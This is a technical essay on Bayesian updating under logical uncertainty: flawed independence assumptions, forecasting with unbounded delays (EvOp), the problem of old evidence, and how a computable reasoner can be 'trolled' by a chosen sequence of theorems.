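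Those assumptions can hold for one hypothesis and its negation. They cause a problem when the program makes both of them about each of three or more hypotheses of which exactly one is true, such as three possible minerals in the same rock. In 1981 Pednault, Zucker and Muresan claimed to prove that, in that case, no evidence could change any probability.

Glymour (1985), in *Independence Assumptions and Bayesian Updating*, disproved this claim with a small counterexample. There are three equally likely hypotheses. One piece of evidence is equivalent to a coin toss unrelated to any of them. A second is true exactly when the first hypothesis is true. Both independence assumptions hold for all three hypotheses, yet learning that the second piece is true shows that the first hypothesis is true. Glymour traced the mistake to an algebraic error in a 1972 paper by Hussain, whose result Pednault and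 colleagues had used. He left open whether their claim would hold if the evidence never ruled a hypothesis out completely.

It doesn't, as Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, showed with further counterexamples, but he also rescued most of the claim. Under the same assumptions, at most one piece of evidence can change the probability of any given hypothesis. Here is one of his examples, with four equally likely hypotheses and two pieces of evidence, E₁ and E₂:

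| If this is true | Probability of E₁ | Probability of E₂ |
|---|---|---|
| H₁ | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| H₂ | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| H₃ | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| H₄ | 1/2 | 2/3 |

E₁ can change only the probabilities of H₁ and H₂, and E₂ can change only those of H₃ and H₄.

The proof is short. Let C be P(E₁ and E₂) − P(E₁)P(E₂), which is zero if the two pieces of evidence are independent before anyone knows which hypothesis is true. For each hypothesis Hᵢ, let aᵢ be P(E₁ | Hᵢ) − P(E₁), and let bᵢ be the same difference for E₂. Independence given Hᵢ and independence given its negation together imply that

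(1 − P(Hᵢ)) × C = P(Hᵢ) × aᵢ × bᵢ

Summed over all n hypotheses, the left side of this equation is (n − 1)C, because the probabilities of the hypotheses sum to 1. The right side is C, because E₁ and E₂ are independent given each hypothesis, so any association between them must come from the hypotheses. Since (n − 1)C = C, C must be zero if n is 3 or more. Then aᵢ × bᵢ is zero for every hypothesis with positive probability, so either E₁ or E₂ gives the learner no information about that hypothesis. If n is 2, the equation holds for any C, so multiplying the ratios for a hypothesis and its negation is harmless.

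Johnson blames the assumption that the pieces of evidence are independent given that the hypothesis is false. If two thermometers have unrelated errors and the true temperature is known to be 20 degrees, one reading doesn't change the probability of the other. But if the learner knows only that the temperature is not 20 degrees, a reading of 19 on one thermometer makes a reading of 19 on the other much more likely.

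Suppose the temperature is equally likely to be 19, 20 or 21, and each of two thermometers is right with probability 0.8 and shows each wrong value with probability 0.1. One reads 19 and the other reads 21. This pair of readings has probability 0.08 if the temperature is 19 or 21, and 0.01 if it is 20, so the probability of 20 should be 0.01 / 0.17, or about 5.9%. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios for "20" against "not 20" gives only 2.4%. Multiplying the corresponding ratios for 19 and 21 gives 47.1% each, so the three probabilities are incoherent because they add up to 96.5%.

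The learner can fix this by assuming independence only given each specific hypothesis. For each hypothesis separately, the learner multiplies P(E | Hᵢ) over the pieces of evidence, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Glymour notes that Pearl and Kim had already argued for this, and that it makes an efficient updating scheme. It is easy to apply in the thermometer example, but it requires a full list of hypotheses, each specific enough to account for everything the results have in common. "The program is wrong somehow" usually isn't specific enough, though "the program is correct" and "the program has this particular bug" may be.

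### Predicting computations that are too large to run

A learner that doesn't know which results share a source may hope to learn whom to trust from track records, but copied results can distort those too. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, encountered this problem while studying how to predict computations too large to run from the results of smaller ones. In their example, a learner watches many runs of a physics simulator in small environments and has to predict where a ball will end up in a large one. As computers complete larger runs, the learner gets the answers to its old predictions, but by then it is predicting even larger runs, so the delay between a prediction and its answer keeps growing.

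To show what such delays can do, they describe an environment made of fair coins. The first coin supplies one outcome, the second supplies the next ten, and the kth supplies 10ᵏ⁻¹, with all of a coin's outcomes the same. A forecaster must predict all of a coin's outcomes before seeing any of them. For each outcome, it states a probability p of heads and loses (1 − p)² if the coin landed heads and p² if tails.

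Always saying 0.5 gives the lowest possible expected loss, exactly 1/4 per prediction. A gambler who always says 1 loses nothing on heads and 1 on tails, for an expected loss of 1/2, but still has the lower total at times. After four coins there have been 1,111 predictions, and the steady forecaster has lost 277.75. If the fourth coin landed heads, the gambler has lost at most 111, even if every earlier coin landed tails. If it landed tails, the gambler has lost at least 1,000. The latest coin always supplies more than nine-tenths of the predictions so far, so it decides the ranking almost by itself, and the gambler is ahead after about half the coins, however many are tossed.

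Researchers in this field usually judge a forecaster by its regret, which is its total loss minus the smallest total loss of any forecaster it is compared with. A good learner's expected regret per prediction should shrink to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no forecaster can achieve this with the repeated coins if the comparison includes both a gambler who always says heads and one who always says tails. Whichever way the latest coin landed, one of the two gamblers was right about it and has lost less than 0.1 per prediction overall. Every forecaster's expected loss is at least 0.25 per prediction, because the coins are fair and unpredictable. So the expected regret is at least 0.15 per prediction after each coin, however many coins came before.

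A Bayesian who treats all the outcomes as independent would do even worse. Suppose she compares the hypothesis that each outcome has a 0.9 probability of heads with the hypothesis that the probability is 0.5. A thousand heads from the fourth coin multiply the odds in favour of 0.9 by 1.8¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²⁵⁵, when they should multiply the odds by only 1.8 because they all come from one toss. If the fifth coin lands tails, its ten thousand outcomes multiply the odds by about 10⁻⁶⁹⁹⁰.

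Giving later predictions less weight helps in some environments but not in others. Dividing the loss on the nth prediction by 10n makes each coin count about equally, but if the kth coin supplies 10 to the power 10ᵏ outcomes instead, the latest coin dominates again. Garrabrant and colleagues grant that there may be a suitable weighting for each environment, but choosing it would amount to telling the learner in advance which forecaster is best.

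Later research on long delays doesn't solve this problem. *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays*, by Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin, gives an upper bound on regret for learners who choose repeatedly among a fixed set of actions. The bound grows with the square root of the total delay. With the repeated coins, the total delay grows at least as fast as the square of the number of predictions, so a bound of this kind would allow regret to grow in proportion to the number of predictions. No algorithm could prevent that growth, because the argument with the two gamblers applies to every forecaster.

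### EvOp

The gamblers profit because a thousand predictions about one coin count as a thousand successes. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm, EvOp, that scores a forecaster on a new prediction only if the forecaster made it after the previous scored outcome was known. It works from a list of forecasters f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, which may be infinite, and forecasters may abstain. Whenever EvOp has to make a prediction, it does the following:

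1. It takes two forecasters, fᵢ and fⱼ, and a threshold 1/m, and goes through the past in order until it finds a prediction on which the two differed by more than 1/m. It marks that prediction for scoring and skips everything else until the point where the outcome became known. Then it looks for the next disagreement.
2. It adds up fᵢ's loss minus fⱼ's loss over the marked predictions. For each one it also subtracts a small allowance in fᵢ's favour. With squared error this is ε/m², where ε is any fixed number between 0 and 1. A low total is good for fᵢ.
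3. It adds i − j − m to the total and finds the largest value over all rivals fⱼ and all thresholds. This is fᵢ's worst score. Forecasters further down the list start with a handicap, both when EvOp judges them and when they act as rivals.
4. It copies the current prediction of the forecaster whose worst score is lowest.

The allowance means that a rival has to beat fᵢ by a margin that grows with the number of comparisons, so a lucky streak is unlikely to be enough. The allowance is still too small to protect a bad forecaster. If fⱼ gives the true probabilities and fᵢ is off by more than 1/m, the squared error of fᵢ is higher by more than 1/m² on average, which exceeds an allowance of ε/m². The handicaps prevent one of infinitely many rivals from looking good by chance, and they mean that EvOp has to check only finitely many forecasters and thresholds.

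With the repeated coins, EvOp scores at most one prediction per coin. On each scored prediction, the gambler either gains 1/4 on the steady forecaster or falls 3/4 behind. It therefore falls behind by 1/4 per scored prediction on average, and one lucky coin can no longer make up all its losses.

The main theorem applies to any series of predictions on which some forecaster in the list is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it minimises its expected loss given everything observed so far and that all the outcomes it predicts eventually become known. On that series, the difference between EvOp's loss and the optimal forecaster's loss shrinks to zero. The proof shows that the optimal forecaster's worst score stays bounded, while the score of any forecaster that keeps disagreeing with it by some fixed amount grows without limit. EvOp therefore ends up choosing only among forecasters whose predictions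 approach the optimal ones. With the repeated coins, it settles on 0.5, though its regret against the gamblers stays as bad as everyone else's. Convergence to the optimal predictions seems the right standard here, because the gamblers' lead was not evidence of skill.

The theorem guarantees nothing if no forecaster in the list is optimal. In expectation, an optimal forecaster does at least as well as its rivals on every prediction, so it doesn't matter which predictions EvOp scores. A forecaster that is merely the best available might do badly on the few that EvOp scores. Garrabrant and colleagues left that case to future research. The gap is serious because a learner facing a hard computation can rarely expect any forecaster to have the true probabilities.

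EvOp is also extremely slow. Scoring a hundred coins would take about 10⁹⁹ predictions. The paper's general time bound, which it acknowledges is very weak, applies to a finite list of forecasters that all predict everything and keep disagreeing. The bound comes from repeatedly applying two functions in turn, one that limits how long answers take to arrive and one that limits how long the learner waits for the next disagreement. The number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the acceptable chance of failure. If the answer to the nth prediction arrives at time 10ⁿ, even three repetitions give a bound of about 10 to the power 10¹⁰. If some of the computations never finish, the bound is infinite.

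All of this assumes that the outcomes are random, but the output of a computation is fixed. The theorem carries over to sequences that pass every computable test for randomness, but no program can do better on those than predicting 50% each time. The learner needs a definition of sequences that look random to forecasters with limited computing time, and Garrabrant and colleagues had no satisfactory one. They also had no reason to expect EvOp's predictions to be coherent.

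## Learning that a hypothesis entails what is already known

The predictions of a scientific theory, like the output of a computation, are settled before anyone works them out. Scientists sometimes discover that a new theory explains an observation known for decades, and they take this as strong support for the theory. In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), Clark Glymour argued that Bayes' rule can't account for this support, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of old evidence.

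His best-known example is the orbit of Mercury. The planet's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, shifts a little with every orbit, and Newton's theory left part of the shift unexplained. Astronomers had known this for more than half a century when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity predicts an extra 43 arcseconds per century, which agreed with the measured value of 45, give or take 5. Einstein had not used Mercury's orbit to construct the theory. According to Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, physicists then and now have regarded Mercury's orbit as the most powerful of the theory's three early tests.

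Let H be general relativity and E the extra shift in Mercury's orbit. Physicists in 1915 already knew E, so P(E) = 1, and therefore

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(H)

E also has probability 1 given H and given not-H, so its likelihood ratio is 1. By the usual Bayesian definition, evidence supports a hypothesis only if it raises the hypothesis's probability, so E does not support general relativity.

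Allowing a little doubt about E hardly helps. If P(E) is 0.999 and H entails E, learning E for certain raises the probability of H from 10% to only 10.01%.

Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), separates two questions. One is the historical question of what made Einstein more confident in general relativity in 1915. The other is why Mercury's orbit still counts as good evidence for the theory, even though hearing about it no longer makes any physicist more confident.

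### Treating an entailment as something to learn

Garber answers the historical question by saying that Einstein learned a logical fact, that H entails E. He points out that old evidence sometimes adds nothing. If someone constructs a hypothesis to fit E, its initial probability already reflects the fit, and noticing the fit again shouldn't raise it. A logically omniscient reasoner is in this position with every hypothesis, because it sees at once which known facts each new hypothesis entails. Scientists have to discover these entailments, and a theory of how they learn must allow for that.

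The statistician I. J. Good had already suggested a way to represent such discoveries, which he called evolving or dynamic probability. When a reasoner learns that H entails E, P(E | H) rises to 1 and the other probabilities change as needed to restore coherence. Garber objects that this doesn't determine what the new probabilities should be. Suppose P(H) is 0.4 and P(H and E) is 0.3. The two have to become equal, but the reasoner could lower P(H) to 0.3, raise P(H and E) to 0.4, or raise both to 0.5. The method has a worse defect when E is old evidence, because P(E | H) is already 1 and learning the entailment changes nothing.

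In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), Ian Hacking proposed judging a person's beliefs by what that person knows instead of by everything logic implies. Someone who hasn't worked out that a sentence is a theorem may then give it a probability below 1 without being irrational. Garber rejects this approach because it provides little mathematical structure and relies on the notion of knowledge, which philosophers find hard to define.

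Garber prefers to keep the probability axioms and apply them to a smaller language. Many Bayesians imagine a scientific robot with one language for all of science. Garber compares his version to a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter for the problem. Here those are the hypothesis H, the evidence E, and R, which means "H entails E". Garber treats R as a single unit with no internal structure, so the possible states of the world are all the combinations of true and false for the three sentences. R is false in some of them, so it can have a probability below 1 without breaking the axioms.

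To make R behave like an entailment, Garber adds one condition:

P(E | H and R) = 1

Someone who is sure of H, and sure that H entails E, must also be sure of E. He proves that a person who meets this condition can still doubt almost every entailment in the language.

Garber gives an example in which E is certain and H and R each have a probability of 0.4:

| | H entails E | H does not entail E |
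|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| H is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

When the reasoner learns that H entails E, only the first column remains, and the probability of H rises from 0.4 to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. If the reasoner had learned that H does not entail E, the probability of H would have fallen to 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17. The reasoner conditions on R in the same way as on an observation.

However, the increase depends on the numbers in the table. If they were 0.1 and 0.3 in the top row and 0.3 and 0.3 in the bottom row, H and R would each still have a probability of 0.4, but learning R would lower the probability of H to 0.25. Garber's condition can't rule this out, since it holds whenever E is certain. He shows that learning an entailment *can* raise the probability of a hypothesis, and leaves it to historians to find out whether Einstein's beliefs had the pattern needed for an increase.

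It is also odd for a reasoner to obey the axioms only when the internal structure of its sentences is ignored. If H is "A and B" and E is "A", the axioms make the reasoner certain of "if H, then E" but let it doubt that H entails E. Howson, who credits Ellery Eells with a similar observation, calls this selective blindness. Garber replies that one can add a rule for such simple cases, and that the entailments scientists care about are seldom so simple. Some blindness is also unavoidable, because no program can separate the theorems of arithmetic from the refutable sentences. The main drawback of Garber's method is that someone has to decide which logical connections the reasoner recognizes.

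The logician Haim Gaifman took a similar approach in 2004. He assigned probabilities over a limited set of sentences and required them to respect only the logical relations that a reasoner with limited resources can establish. Neither proposal settles what happens to a reasoner who updates on an endless series of theorems.

### When the discovery should raise the hypothesis

Several philosophers have tried to find conditions under which learning R must raise the probability of H. Sprenger (2015) reviews the main attempts in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* and adds his own.

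Richard Jeffrey published his in 1983, in the same volume as Garber's paper. Let S be the sentence "H entails not-E". R and S can't both be true if H is consistent, and since E is certain, S would refute H. Jeffrey's main assumption is that H would not become less probable if the reasoner learned that it settles the matter one way or the other:

P(H | R or S) ≥ P(H)

Learning "R or S" leaves open the possibility that H is refuted, and learning R removes it. None of H's probability lies in the cases where S is true, so

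P(H | R) = P(H | R or S) × (P(R) + P(S)) / P(R)

The last factor is greater than 1, so H gains.

John Earman noticed that if R and S are equally likely, the last factor is 2, so the probability of H must at least double. The assumption therefore can't hold for any hypothesis that starts above 50%, yet there is no obvious reason why old evidence couldn't support a theory that is already probable.

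Sprenger doubts the assumption. Jeffrey supported it with the example of Newton, who valued his theory of gravitation partly because he was convinced it would have implications for the tides, though he did not yet know what they were. Sprenger replies that this is a good reason to work on a theory but not a reason to believe it. A theory that makes more definite claims has more ways to be wrong. This objection seems right, and it removes most of the support for Jeffrey's condition.

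Earman considered two replacements. The first requires H to be more probable given R than given that H entails neither E nor not-E. The result then follows because P(H) is an average of P(H | R), that lower value, and the zero that H gets if it entails not-E. But anyone who doubted that R supports H would doubt this condition too. The second, which Jeffrey had also suggested, requires the reasoner to be certain from the start that H entails either E or not-E. P(H | R) is then P(H) / P(R), which is larger than P(H). Earman thought this condition too strong, and it doesn't fit the history, because Einstein noted in his paper on Mercury that he had no proof that his solution of the equations was the only one.

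Sprenger's own conditions use the probabilities of a scientist who understands the theory but doesn't know the whole observational record, so P(E) is below 1. He requires that:

- P(E | H and R) = 1;
- P(E | not-H and R) = P(E | not-H and not-R), and both are above 0;
- P(E | H and not-R) is less than the odds of R given H divided by the odds of R given not-H.

The second condition means that the predictions of a false theory are irrelevant. If Steven has cancelled his ski trip, learning that he would have bought a new jacket for it doesn't change how likely he is to buy one. The third condition holds as long as H and R don't count too strongly against each other and E isn't close to certain when H is true but doesn't entail E.

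Sprenger proves from these assumptions that P(H | E and R) is greater than P(H | E). Suppose H has a prior probability of 0.2, and R has a probability of 0.1 whether or not H is true. Suppose also that E has a probability of 0.05 if H is false, and 0.3 if H is true but doesn't entail E. Before anyone has derived E from H, the probability of E given H is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. The likelihood ratio is 0.37 / 0.05 = 7.4, so E raises the probability of H to about 0.65. Once the scientist learns R, the probability of E given H is 1, the likelihood ratio is 20, and the probability of H rises to about 0.83.

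In this example, R alone is no evidence for H. It supports H only by turning a vague expectation of E into a definite prediction. That seems the most natural account of what happened in 1915, and it also gives the right result in other cases. If the theorist adjusted H until it accounted for E, then E makes it certain that H will do so, and R adds nothing. Sprenger also proves a version for theories that explain E without strictly entailing it, where P(E | H and R) is slightly below 1.

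Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, likewise drop the requirement that H entail E. They consider the sentence "H is a satisfactory explanation of E" and the same sentence about H's nearest competitor. As Howson describes the result, four constraints on these sentences imply that learning that H explains E makes H more probable, whatever the value of P(E). The constraints hold, for example, if H is more probable in every case where it explains E than in any case where it doesn't, whether or not the competitor explains E. This assumption is easy to accept, but it is close to the conclusion. Howson objects that whether H explains E should already follow from the reasoner's background beliefs about what makes a good explanation, so a coherent reasoner could not be unsure of it.

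In *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, Kinney (2019) accepts Garber's solution for the sake of argument but finds these two attempts to extend it to looser kinds of explanation either unsound or poorly motivated. In *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, Eva and Hartmann (2019) propose instead that a hypothesis gains support when people become more confident that it is the only way to explain the known evidence.

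Glymour knew of Garber's idea before his own book came out and thought it correct in a sense. He agreed that scientists discover a logical or structural connection between theory and evidence, but he thought the connection itself mattered and degrees of belief were at best a by-product. Garber answers that one can't judge from connections alone how strong the support is. On Glymour's account, scientists may use other theories to connect a hypothesis to the data, and with suitable choices they could connect an equation in physics to a sociological survey. Such a connection has to be distinguished from Einstein's derivation somehow, and the probability of the connecting theories is an obvious candidate for doing so.

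### Leaving the old evidence out

None of this explains why Mercury's orbit is still evidence now that everybody knows about the entailment. A common answer is to use the probabilities we would assign if we did not know E. Howson defended this view for years. It works well when H is a hypothesis about the bias of a coin and E is a series of tosses, because each possible bias gives the tosses a definite probability that does not depend on whether anyone has seen the result.

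In harder cases, it is unclear what to remove. Someone who forgets E but keeps the rest of her knowledge may be able to deduce E again from what is left. Charles Chihara pointed out in 1987 that deleting only E therefore doesn't work if her background knowledge includes all its own logical consequences. She could instead go back to what she believed just before she learned E, but there may be no such moment if her confidence in E grew gradually. The theory also might not have existed without E. Sprenger concludes that this approach often can't determine whether E supports the theory strongly, weakly or not at all, even when everyone agrees that it gives some support.

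A different measure of support avoids some of these questions. David Christensen proposed comparing P(H | E) with P(H | not-E) instead of with P(H). If H entails E, then P(H | not-E) is 0, so the difference between the two equals P(H | E), which may be large even when E is nearly certain. But when P(E) is exactly 1, calculating P(H | not-E) requires dividing by zero, so one must again decide what degrees of belief to suppose in place of the actual ones.

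By 2017 Howson had given up the counterfactual answer for a different reason. In subjective Bayesianism, probabilities represent a person's actual beliefs, and a person who knows E has to give it probability 1, so pretending not to know E contradicts the theory. He turned to objective Bayesianism, in which a probability is a relation between a sentence and a specified body of information, regardless of who knows that information. One can then leave E out of the information without pretending that anyone doesn't know it. Roger Rosenkrantz had made the same proposal in 1983.

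Howson's calculation for Mercury uses the odds form of Bayes' rule. Given general relativity and the other physics of the time, the probability of the observed shift is 1. Given Newton's theory, the only serious rival, it is extremely small, because the unexplained 45 arcseconds were far outside the margin of error. The likelihood ratio is therefore enormous, and the exact prior hardly matters. If the ratio were a million, even prior odds of 1 to 10,000 would become 100 to 1.

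We can't leave out the prior. Howson imagines a hundred tosses of a fair-looking coin and the hypothesis that the coin lands heads exactly as many times as was observed and that most of the Moon is made of green cheese. This hypothesis entails the result, so its likelihood ratio is large, but nobody should believe it. Howson thinks general relativity had a reasonable prior because of its simplicity and unity, though he doesn't think anyone could put a number on it.

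He also argues that Garber misidentified the evidence. Einstein and nearly every physicist since have said that Mercury's orbit confirms general relativity, not that a theorem about general relativity does. Discovering the entailment raised Einstein's confidence, but that doesn't make the entailment evidence, since a drug might also have raised his confidence.

Howson's calculation answers the standing question well, but something like Garber's method is still needed because the calculation starts from P(E | H) = 1. Einstein didn't know that value before the derivation and had to estimate it. Howson regards logical omniscience as no more troubling for probability than for deductive logic, which people still use even though they can't always tell whether a statement is a theorem. But he grants that Bayesians urgently need an account of evidence in pure mathematics. The objective version also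 requires deciding which facts go into the background information, which can be hard when E is closely connected to many of them.

Jefferys, in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, goes further and claims that Glymour's original argument contains an elementary error. That criticism may be fair on the standing question of whether known evidence supports a hypothesis, if probabilities are relative to stated information. It is less convincing about 1915, when Einstein learned only the result of a derivation.

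### Yablo on equivalent sentences as different evidence

Garber lets a reasoner give different probabilities to logically equivalent sentences. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, gives them equal probabilities but allows them to support different conclusions. He challenges rigidity, the assumption that learning E leaves every probability conditional on E unchanged, and doesn't discuss old evidence.

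In Yablo's main example, Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a fair coin, and a learner finds out that Al's coin or Betty's, or both, landed heads. Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1/3 that both did and 1/6 that all three coins did. Yablo agrees with those numbers if the learner only reads a sign ruling out two tails. The numbers change if the learner instead watches Al's and Betty's coins on a stage, without knowing which is whose, and sees the left one land heads while a curtain hides the other in mid-air. The hidden coin is as likely to be heads as tails, so the probability that both landed heads is 1/2, and the probability that all three did is 1/4.

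Yablo therefore proposes a rule that takes account of how E might have come to be true. It considers each fact m that the observation might have revealed:

new P(H) = sum over m of [new P(the observation revealed m) × old P(H | the observation revealed m)]

In the stage example, the learner saw either Al's coin or Betty's land heads, each with probability 1/2. In both cases, the probability that all three coins landed heads was 1/4, so the answer is 1/4. The rule adapts Jeffrey's rule for updating on uncertain evidence.

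An ordinary Bayesian can reply that the learner knows more than E. She also knows that the coin on the left landed heads, and updating on that gives 1/2 and 1/4 without any new rule. The same remedy works in the Monty Hall problem. Yablo sees nothing definitively wrong with this reply, but he thinks a full description of how evidence arrives would often be too complicated for anyone to state, let alone assign probabilities to in advance. That is a serious practical problem, but the stage example doesn't show that Bayes' rule gives wrong answers when the learner can state all her evidence.

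The reply is harder to apply when only the wording differs. A doctor might say that an ankle is sprained, or that it is "sprained, or sprained and broken". The two statements are true in the same cases. If a sprain and a break are independent and each has a probability of 1/2, Bayes' rule leaves the probability of a break at 1/2 after either statement. Yablo says the second statement should raise it. The learner might think the doctor is equally likely to have found only that the ankle is sprained or that it is both sprained and broken. If the first finding would leave the probability of a break at 1/2, the new probability is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4. A Bayesian could get a similar increase by updating on the doctor's choice of the longer sentence, but would need to know when doctors talk that way.

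Yablo also applies his rule to a puzzle by Alexander Pruss, in which infinitely many people each roll a fair die that they can't see. An angel announces that all but finitely many of them rolled a six. One person's roll can't affect whether that is true, so the announcement is equivalent to "all but finitely many of the *others* rolled a six". The others' dice are independent of that person's, so the usual argument leaves each person's chance of having rolled a six at 1/6. Yablo's rule raises it to at least 1/2. To get that figure, he assumes that a given person's die is at least as likely as not to be among the sixes the angel saw, which is an assumption about how the angel gathered the evidence.

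## Updating on theorems as they are proved

Garber's reasoner learns only one entailment, but a working mathematician learns one theorem after another, and it seems natural to update on each one as evidence. If a program can compute the mathematician's probabilities, they can't all start out right, so there are always more theorems to learn. One hopes that the probabilities at least improve as the mathematician learns more theorems, and that they eventually converge.

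Abram Demski showed that this can fail badly, because someone who chooses which theorems to reveal, and in what order, can push the reasoner's probabilities up and down as far and as often as they like without saying anything false. Demski calls such beliefs trollable. *An Untrollable Mathematician*, his follow-up, presents a remedy by Sam Eisenstat that keeps Bayes' rule but changes what the reasoner updates on.

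### Halving the odds with a true theorem

The simplest proof is mainly Garrabrant's. It makes three assumptions about the reasoner's probabilities:

- a program can compute them;
- they respect "and", "or" and "not", so sentences with the same truth table get the same probability;
- no theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) has probability 0.

These requirements are modest. The reasoner doesn't have to recognise any theorem whose proof needs more than truth tables, and the third assumption only ensures that it can update on any theorem that someone proves.

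Take any sentence x with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. There must be a theorem t for which P(t | x) is at most 1/2. Suppose there were none, so that every theorem had a probability above 1/2 given x. The negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem, so every refutable sentence would have a probability below 1/2 given x. A program could then sort theorems from refutable sentences by computing P(s | x) for each sentence s and comparing it with 1/2, and no program can do that. (If the program can only approximate the probabilities, the same argument works with 0.51 in place of 1/2.)

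The troll now announces that x implies t, which is a theorem because t is a theorem and anything implies a theorem. The implication is false only when x is true and t is false. So it was certain to be true if x is false, and its probability was P(t | x) if x is true. The likelihood ratio is therefore P(t | x) divided by 1, which is at most 1/2, and the odds of x fall by at least half.

Suppose x starts at 1/2 and P(t | x) is 1/2. Then "x and t" has probability 1/4, "x and not t" has probability 1/4, and "not x" has probability 1/2. The announcement rules out "x and not t", so the probability of x falls to (1/4) / (3/4), or 1/3.

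The new probabilities satisfy the same three assumptions, so the troll can find another theorem and repeat the process. Ten steps reduce even odds to 1:1,024 or lower. To raise the probability of x, he lowers the probability of not-x in the same way: he finds a theorem t with P(t | not-x) at most 1/2 and announces that not-x implies t. If each step changes the odds by a factor of exactly two, twenty upward steps raise the odds of x from 1:1,024 to 1,024:1.

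If P(t | x) is 0, announcing t sends the probability of x to 0, and no later update can raise it. A troll can therefore keep moving the probability of x up and down forever only if no theorem completely rules out x or its negation for the reasoner.

The troll can find the right theorem by mechanical search. He lists the theorems of PA one by one and computes P(t | x) for each until the probability is low enough, and the proof guarantees that he will succeed. He may need far more computing time than his victim. Demski hoped for a reasoner that only a troll with more computing power could mislead, but thought such a result unlikely.

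The trick depends on the troll telling the reasoner that x has a doubtful-looking consequence, t, without revealing that t is true anyway. In the example, suppose t would also have had a probability of 1/2 if x were false. If the reasoner then learned t, the remaining cases would be "x and t" and "not x and t", each with an original probability of 1/4, so the probability of x would return to 1/2.

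A single update of this kind can be reasonable. The Banach–Tarski theorem says that, given the axiom of choice, one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds that conclusion hard to believe may sensibly become less confident in the axiom. The problem is that a computable reasoner never runs out of unrecognised consequences on either side of any question.

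If PA leaves x open, no proof will ever show a belief about x to be wrong. But x can also be a theorem that nobody has proved yet, and a troll can then make the reasoner almost certain that x is false until the proof appears. Demski was less concerned about outsiders than about reasoners who do this to themselves. A mathematician has to decide which proofs to look for next, and an unlucky order would have the same effect as a malicious one.

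The problem would disappear if the language were restricted to sentences that quantify only over bounded ranges, such as "some number below a million has this property". Mercier and colleagues point out that probabilities for these sentences are computable. A program can check each sentence case by case and give it the correct probability of 0 or 1 from the start, so a troll has nothing to reveal. Mercier and colleagues dismiss the restriction as draconian, because almost every interesting statement in mathematics is about all numbers.

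### Learning that a theorem is provable

In the Monty Hall problem, the player avoids the mistake by updating on the host's report instead of on the fact reported. Demski tried the apparent equivalent for theorems, updating on "t is provable" instead of on t, but it doesn't help.

His reasoner accepts that whatever PA proves is true, and it reasons about provability in a logic simple enough for a program to decide. The troll now targets the claim that PA doesn't refute x. By the same argument about sorting sentences, there is a theorem t for which the reasoner's probability that PA doesn't refute t, given that PA doesn't refute x, is at most 1/2. The troll announces that "x implies t" is provable.

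If PA refutes x, it proves that x implies anything, so the announcement was certain to be true. If PA doesn't refute x, the announcement can be true only if PA doesn't refute t either, since a refutation of t would then give a refutation of x. The announcement therefore had probability at most 1/2 in that case, and the odds that PA doesn't refute x fall by at least half. The reasoner believes that refutable sentences are false, so it can't give x a higher probability than "PA doesn't refute x". As the troll pushes the probability of "PA doesn't refute x" towards 0, the probability of x must fall towards 0 too. Applying the same method to the negation of x raises the probability of x.

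This works only while the reasoner gives nonzero probability both to PA proving x and to PA refuting x. Demski shows that this remains true forever for some sentences. Otherwise, a program could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by waiting to see which of the two probabilities dropped to 0 first, and no program can do that. The troll can therefore mix his own announcements into an ordinary stream of theorems so that some probabilities keep returning arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1.

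"t is provable" doesn't capture the report of t, because it is another timeless fact of arithmetic. It leaves out that somebody chose to announce t, and what he could have announced instead. When Demski discussed the result with colleagues, one of them said the update goes wrong because it ignores the reporting rule. A mathematician who expects a troll to present evidence against x needn't become less confident in x when he does. Demski agreed but had no good way to model the troll.

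He could also have given up Bayes' rule for theorems. He didn't because he thought a reasoner that revised its beliefs in any other way would disagree in advance with its later self and want to redesign itself. He later decided that he had conflated trusting one's future judgement with updating by Bayes' rule. Someone can trust her future judgement in the sense that, if she learned she would one day give x a probability of 70%, she would adopt 70% now. This commits her to updating by Bayes' rule only if she can predict exactly how she will react to each proof, which she can't do when her future reasoning involves calculations too long for her to carry out today. This seems right, and it means that a reasoner can give up Bayesian updates on theorems without disagreeing in advance with its later self.

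### Updating on "announced at step n"

Eisenstat found a way to keep them. His prior treats mathematics as a stream of announcements and describes how the stream is produced:

1. Give every sentence a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The weight of a sentence is the chance of drawing it at random.
2. Draw a sentence and write it down.
3. Draw another. If it contradicts what is already on the list, throw it back and draw again. Otherwise, add it to the list.
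4. Continue for ever. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it appears somewhere on the list.

"Contradicts" here means that a truth table can reveal the conflict. For example, "A and B" contradicts "not A", but a contradiction that takes real mathematics to find does not count. A program can therefore always check for contradictions in this sense, though the time needed may grow exponentially with the number of sentences.

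Demski had proposed a prior that drew sentences in this way. Eisenstat interpreted the list as the order in which theorems reach the reasoner. When t is the nth theorem to be proved and reach the reasoner, the reasoner updates on "the nth sentence on the list is t". It then expects the rest of the list to come from further draws.

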